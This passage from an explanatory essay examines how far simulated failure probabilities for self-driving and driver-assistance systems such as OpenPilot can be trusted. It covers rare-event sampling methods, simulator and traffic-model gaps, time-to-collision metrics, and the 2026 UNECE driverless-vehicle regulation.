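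The later methods are less exposed to this problem because they follow a whole population of drives and don't have to fit them with a simple distribution. O'Kelly reports that splitting and bridge sampling both found four distinct kinds of failure in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, though nobody had specified what to look for, and he contrasts this with the 2018 method. The rocket results are also reassuring, because Sinha and colleagues checked them against 50 million naive simulations and the overall error of 10% is too small for a large region to have been missed. But they could run only 2 million simulations for each racer, so the racers' errors in the table cover only random variation and wouldn't reveal a consistent underestimate.

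Arief and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the failures, find the most likely failure in each part of the enclosed region, and sample around each one. Under certain conditions, this gives an upper limit on the failure probability that doesn't depend on finding every failure. The main one is that making a failing case more extreme in every respect never makes it safe. Driving may often violate this condition. In O'Kelly's T-junction example, failures were scattered among safe runs.

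The safeguard also makes the estimate less precise. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) simulated one car cutting in front of the ego vehicle while another tailgated it. The upper limit needed 13 times fewer simulations than naive sampling but was 5 times too high. A version without the guarantee was within about 1% of the right answer but needed only 2.4 times fewer simulations than naive sampling.

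*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) partly defends simpler samplers. It argues that the usual tests of a sampler can be too strict, since an estimate may be close to the truth with high probability even when its theoretical variance is very high. That is reasonable if the failures the sampler missed are much rarer than the ones it found, but engineers testing a black box usually don't know whether they are. The paper also cautions about underestimation.

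### Later methods

The best-known later result is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Shuo Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and removed the uneventful parts of each drive from the training data. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, and also tried the method with a real car on a test track among simulated traffic.

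Newer statistical work deals more directly with missed regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with a sampler that has many peaks, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities down to 1 in 100,000 on numerical examples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds the likely error of an estimate from a finite sample. Such guarantees usually require knowing how large a weight can get. In the bell-curve example, a single draw from the missed region would have a weight of at least 26 billion.

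The most realistic recent test is on a commercial self-driving truck. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Naive sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, a reinforcement-learning method called adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 further runs, but tended to repeat a single pattern. A second method, which trained a diffusion model to generate the errors, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs after similar training, but these were more varied and much more likely to occur under the assumed sensor errors. By the study's measure, the truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine, and the other five were due to the planner.

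These methods found failures in a far more capable system than the ones O'Kelly and colleagues tested in 2018. But neither the 95% nor the nine collisions is an estimate of how often the truck would crash, because both methods make collisions more common by design, and Warner and colleagues did not reweight the results to estimate an overall probability.

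## How far can a probability computed in simulation be trusted on real roads?

Better sampling reduces only the random error in an estimate. If a simulator renders rain badly, or its traffic has too few reckless drivers, every simulated drive repeats the mistake, so running more drives doesn't help. A test of a product that people were already using on public roads shows how large this problem might be.

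### The OpenPilot test

Comma AI's OpenPilot steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) ran its actual software, including the neural networks, in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Each drive lasted at most ten seconds, on a kilometre of highway with a bend in the middle and five other cars. For each drive they drew 426 random numbers, which set the weather, every car's starting position and speed, and the behaviour of the other drivers. They counted a drive as a failure if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

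About 1 drive in 10,000 failed. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second drive covers 200 metres, so 10,000 drives cover 2,000 kilometres, or about 1,250 miles per failure. The reference figure came from about 160,000 randomly drawn drives, so it is based on about 16 failures and has a random error of roughly 25%.

OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. At one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have failed about 8,000 times, but Norden and colleagues note the lack of publicly discussed incidents.

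Human supervision could explain a lot of this, because the simulation had no human driver to take over. In 2018 Comma AI claimed one disengagement (human takeover) per hour of driving. At the simulated speed, it takes 28 hours to drive the 1,250 miles between simulated failures, so drivers would have taken over about 28 times for each failure. That is more than enough takeovers, but the figure doesn't show how many prevented a crash. Even if drivers had caught 99 of every 100 failures, 80 would have remained.

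The definition of failure also includes near misses that nobody would report, but this probably explains only a little of the gap. A car closing on another at 5 metres per second is half a metre away when the time-to-collision reaches 0.1 seconds, and even with hard braking it needs about a metre and a half to lose that speed. Most failures in which OpenPilot closed on a car ahead would therefore have ended in a collision, though sometimes a light one.

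The traffic model may have made highway driving look more dangerous than it is. Norden and colleagues drew each car's starting position and speed independently, whereas real drivers match their speed to the car in front. Converting the result to miles then treats every ten seconds on the highway as a new random draw of positions and speeds, although most of the time a car simply continues as it was. By their weather formula, it also rained in about 42% of the drives, and heavy rain was one of the conditions that caused errors in OpenPilot's vision system. Real owners may drive in much less rain, or switch the system off when the rain is heavy.

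The gap could also come from the simulator itself or from under-reporting, since Comma AI had released no rigorous safety statistics and minor crashes don't make the news. We can't tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributes. Supervision alone might account for the gap, in which case the estimate could be roughly right for an unsupervised OpenPilot.

O'Kelly repeated the test in his thesis, when OpenPilot had driven 20 million miles on real roads. About 1.4 in every 10,000 of the 150,000 simulated drives failed. If these drives were as long as those in the earlier test, that is about one failure every 900 miles, a rate that would produce more than 20,000 failures over the 20 million road miles. The two tests' estimates agree to within random error, but both tests used the same simulator and traffic model, so the agreement is not evidence about real roads.

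Checking the simulation against milder events would take less driving. In the 2019 simulations, the time-to-collision fell below 0.8 seconds in about 1 drive in 1,000, or once every 125 miles. At that rate, a few instrumented cars should record about 100 such events in 12,500 miles of supervised driving, minus those that an alert driver prevented. A large disagreement between the road and simulated rates would be a good reason to distrust the simulated figure for rarer events, though agreement wouldn't prove that figure right.

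### Errors in the simulator

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the road. O'Kelly worked on it with Hongrui Zheng, Dhruv Karthik and Rahul Mangharam, using one-tenth-scale racing cars. To model vehicle dynamics, they identified the real car's physical parameters, such as its mass, tyre friction and cornering stiffness, and used them in the simulator. For camera images, which were harder to match, they compared the colour and spatial complexity of real and simulated images, then adjusted the simulated lighting to bring the two closer. They also varied textures, lighting and obstacles at random so that a system trained in the simulator wouldn't depend on the simulator's details. This helps with training, but random variation doesn't make each condition occur as often as it really does, which an estimate of risk requires.

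The most obvious gap in the OpenPilot test was radar. Most cars running OpenPilot had it, but CARLA couldn't simulate it, and Norden and colleagues accept that it might have prevented some of the crashes. Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, later tested OpenPilot in CARLA with simulated radar. When the car ahead was stationary, OpenPilot almost always hit it at speeds above 4.5 metres per second, about 10 miles per hour. This is a harsh test, because Comma AI says the system isn't designed for emergency collision avoidance, and it doesn't measure the crash rate in ordinary traffic. But the result suggests that radar wouldn't have prevented every crash in the simulator.

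Rendering matters because the failures that Norden and colleagues found mostly involved what the camera could see. They fell into four groups, combining direct sunlight or heavy rain with a small or large difference in speed between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car because the best guess of its position had shifted forward. This is a real flaw in OpenPilot's code, but how far to trust the estimate of how often it would cause a crash depends on whether CARLA's glare affects the network as real glare does, which can't be established by simulation alone.

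Software timing can also differ. OpenPilot's components normally run asynchronously, but Norden and colleagues made the control components run in a fixed order so that they could repeat their experiments. Failures that depend on messages arriving late could therefore be missing in simulation. Weng and colleagues found that in their setup OpenPilot could crash in one run and stay safe in another from the same starting conditions. For such a system, the safety measure f is random, and Norden and colleagues suggest extending the framework to allow for this.

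### Errors in the base distribution

O'Kelly and colleagues learned only part of the 2018 study's base distribution from data. To model other drivers, they trained two neural networks against each other. The generator takes a car's surroundings as input and outputs steering and acceleration. The discriminator is trained to distinguish those outputs from the actions of real drivers in NGSim, a US Department of Transportation dataset of filmed highway traffic. The generator receives a reward when the discriminator mistakes its outputs for a real driver's actions. They trained several generators and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the weights in the generators' last layer, so that each simulated drive could draw a new style of driving.

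O'Kelly and his colleagues assumed the starting conditions rather than measuring them on a real highway. All six cars started within the same 40 metres of road, each in its own lane, at 10 to 20 metres per second, with the middle of each range the most likely. These are reasonable guesses about a busy highway.

The learned model of human driving has gaps too. Earlier work showed that this kind of imitation reproduces ordinary statistics, such as speeds, lane changes and hard braking. That is weaker evidence about the extreme manoeuvres that cause crashes, because a dataset contains few of them. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that such data also doesn't show how people behave around self-driving cars. In the OpenPilot test, a single draw of the model's weights controlled all five other cars, so the simulation couldn't include one reckless driver among four careful ones.

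Suppose a simulation assumes that another car cuts in front of the ego vehicle in 1 drive in 1,000, and that 1% of those cut-ins end in a crash. The failure probability is then 1 in 100,000. If cut-ins are three times as common on real roads, the true figure is 3 in 100,000. A billion simulated drives would still give 1 in 100,000, with a reported error of about 1%, and nothing in the results would show that the answer was wrong by a factor of three.

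The same example also shows why the approach can be worth using. Engineers can measure the frequency of cut-ins to within 10% from 100,000 drives on real roads, but measuring the crash probability directly to the same precision would take 10 million. So they can use road data to measure how often fairly common events happen, and simulation to estimate the chance that one of them ends in a crash. But the simulated cut-ins have to be as sudden as real ones, or the 1% chance that a cut-in causes a crash will be wrong as well.

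O'Kelly and his co-authors acknowledge this dependence. The 2018 paper calls the probability "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" can be estimated. Sinha and colleagues assume in their bridge-sampling paper that P₀ is known, and warn that a gap between it and reality could make people overconfident in a system. Norden and colleagues call building and validating P₀ an open research question, and say that road testing is best used to confirm simulation evidence, not to replace it.

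Their main reply is that the search still finds dangerous situations when P₀ is wrong. The blinded-camera crash supports this, because engineers can fix the planner without knowing how often drivers face the sun. This is a convincing defence of simulation for debugging, but it doesn't show that the computed probability can be trusted, and that probability is supposed to distinguish O'Kelly's approach from falsification.

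Sinha and colleagues also point to anomaly detection, in which software on the deployed car flags conditions unlike those in the model. This would help with something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, but less with extra cut-ins, because each one looks ordinary. Engineers would notice the increase only by keeping a running count after the car was already on the road.

They also suggest distributional robustness, which means calculating the highest failure probability over a set of distributions near P₀. In the cut-in example, if engineers trust their figure only to within a factor of three, they can report 3 in 100,000 as the worst case. Choosing the set is difficult. Suppose engineers allow any distribution that moves up to one thousandth of the probability from one kind of drive to another. In the worst case, all of it moves onto drives that crash, and the crash probability rises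 from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. For very rare events, a set that looks small can produce a bound that is too pessimistic to use. To get a useful bound, engineers have to base the set on knowledge of traffic, such as how much the frequency of cut-ins varies between cities.

### Errors in the safety measure

Even with a perfect simulator and a perfect model of traffic, the computed probability could be misleading if f measures the wrong thing. In the I-80 experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than other crashes.

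For example, in a head-on or rear-end collision, the centre of a car 4.8 metres long is 2.4 metres from the other car at contact. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the drive scores 0.48 seconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the other car hits the middle of its side at the same closing speed, the distance is 0.9 metres and the score is 0.18 seconds. With a threshold of 0.2 seconds, only the side collision counts as a failure.

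Norden and colleagues fixed this in the OpenPilot test by measuring between the cars' outlines. Time-to-collision has other weaknesses. It is zero for both a scrape and a fatal crash, and it assumes that both cars keep their current motion. A car following 3 metres behind another at 70 miles per hour therefore has an infinite time-to-collision as long as their speeds match. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one measure introduces bias, and suggest using several.

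### What one number leaves out

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise a problem that would remain even if the probability were exactly right. They criticise the claim that self-driving cars are acceptable once they reduce total deaths, but their argument applies to any single measure of risk. In one hypothetical example, a fleet halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and all the remaining ones happen because the cars roll through stop signs. Courts don't excuse a negligent killing because the driver has saved other lives, and Koopman and Widen don't expect the public to excuse a manufacturer on those grounds either.

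Engineers could accommodate part of this by estimating separate failure probabilities for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, though each kind of failure would be rarer than failures overall and so harder to estimate. They would also need a base distribution that includes pedestrians, whereas the highway experiments had only cars. Negligence is harder to accommodate. Koopman and Widen agree with O'Kelly that safety figures should include crashes that other drivers cause, but they also want a separate count of crashes that are the car's fault. That count requires a definition of fault, which O'Kelly's framework is meant to avoid.

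They also worry about failures that many cars share. A faulty software update, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, could affect hundreds of cars in one afternoon. A probability per drive would be the same whether the crashes were spread over a year or all happened that afternoon.

Weng and colleagues object to a single number for a more technical reason. They compared two car-following controllers by mapping the starting conditions from which each avoids a collision. One combined cruise control with emergency braking, and the other was a standard traffic model with gentle brakes. The first was safe in more conditions at short following distances, but the second was safe in more conditions at long ones. Their ranking by failure probability could therefore depend on how much tailgating the base distribution, P₀, contains. An error in P₀ could change that ranking as well as the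 scores, which weakens the common defence that a flawed simulator is still good enough for comparisons.

### Checking simulation against the road

One way to narrow the gap is to run the same scenes in both places. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few real drives with many simulated ones. For each of n real drives, they take a measurement F on the road and the corresponding measurement G from a simulated reconstruction. They then simulate k further scenes, giving measurements G′, and estimate the real-world average as

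(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β is a weight that depends on how closely the simulator tracks reality. If the simulator always reads 2 metres too high, the error enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. The real drives keep the average honest, and the simulated ones reduce the random error.

How much the simulations reduce the variance depends on the correlation, ρ, between F and G. Even with unlimited simulation, the variance can't fall by more than a fraction ρ². Luo and colleagues used 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle when driving at intersections. The correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 83%. Without the simulations, they would have needed 807 real drives to do as well. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations made almost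 no difference until the researchers trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one.

This is good evidence that simulation can make a small amount of road testing more informative, but the method estimates averages, and O'Kelly needs to estimate the extreme tail. Even near misses seem harder to estimate. When Luo and colleagues used a low-compute simulator to predict the results of a more realistic one, the correlation for how often time-to-collision fell below one second at intersections was about 0.43. Without a similar trained model, that limits the reduction in variance to 18%. The method may not work at all for crashes, because if none of the 138 real drives ends in one, F is zero every time and there is no correlation to calculate. Luo and colleagues leave such tail risks to future work.

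Another approach is to predict deaths from less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count. Koopman and Widen cite Waymo's work on this, and say it is not yet known how accurate the predictions are. A bad update that caused several severe crashes at once would make the predictions inaccurate.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria, and must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The European Union, China, Japan, Britain and the United States backed the rules.

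Under the regulation's safety-case approach, the manufacturer assembles an argument and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes posted by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A simulated failure probability could be part of such a case if the manufacturer can defend the simulator that produced it. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limits.

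Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after deployment. This could be the most useful requirement for O'Kelly's method, because cars in service can record how often other drivers cut in, brake hard or tailgate, and engineers can use those counts to correct P₀.
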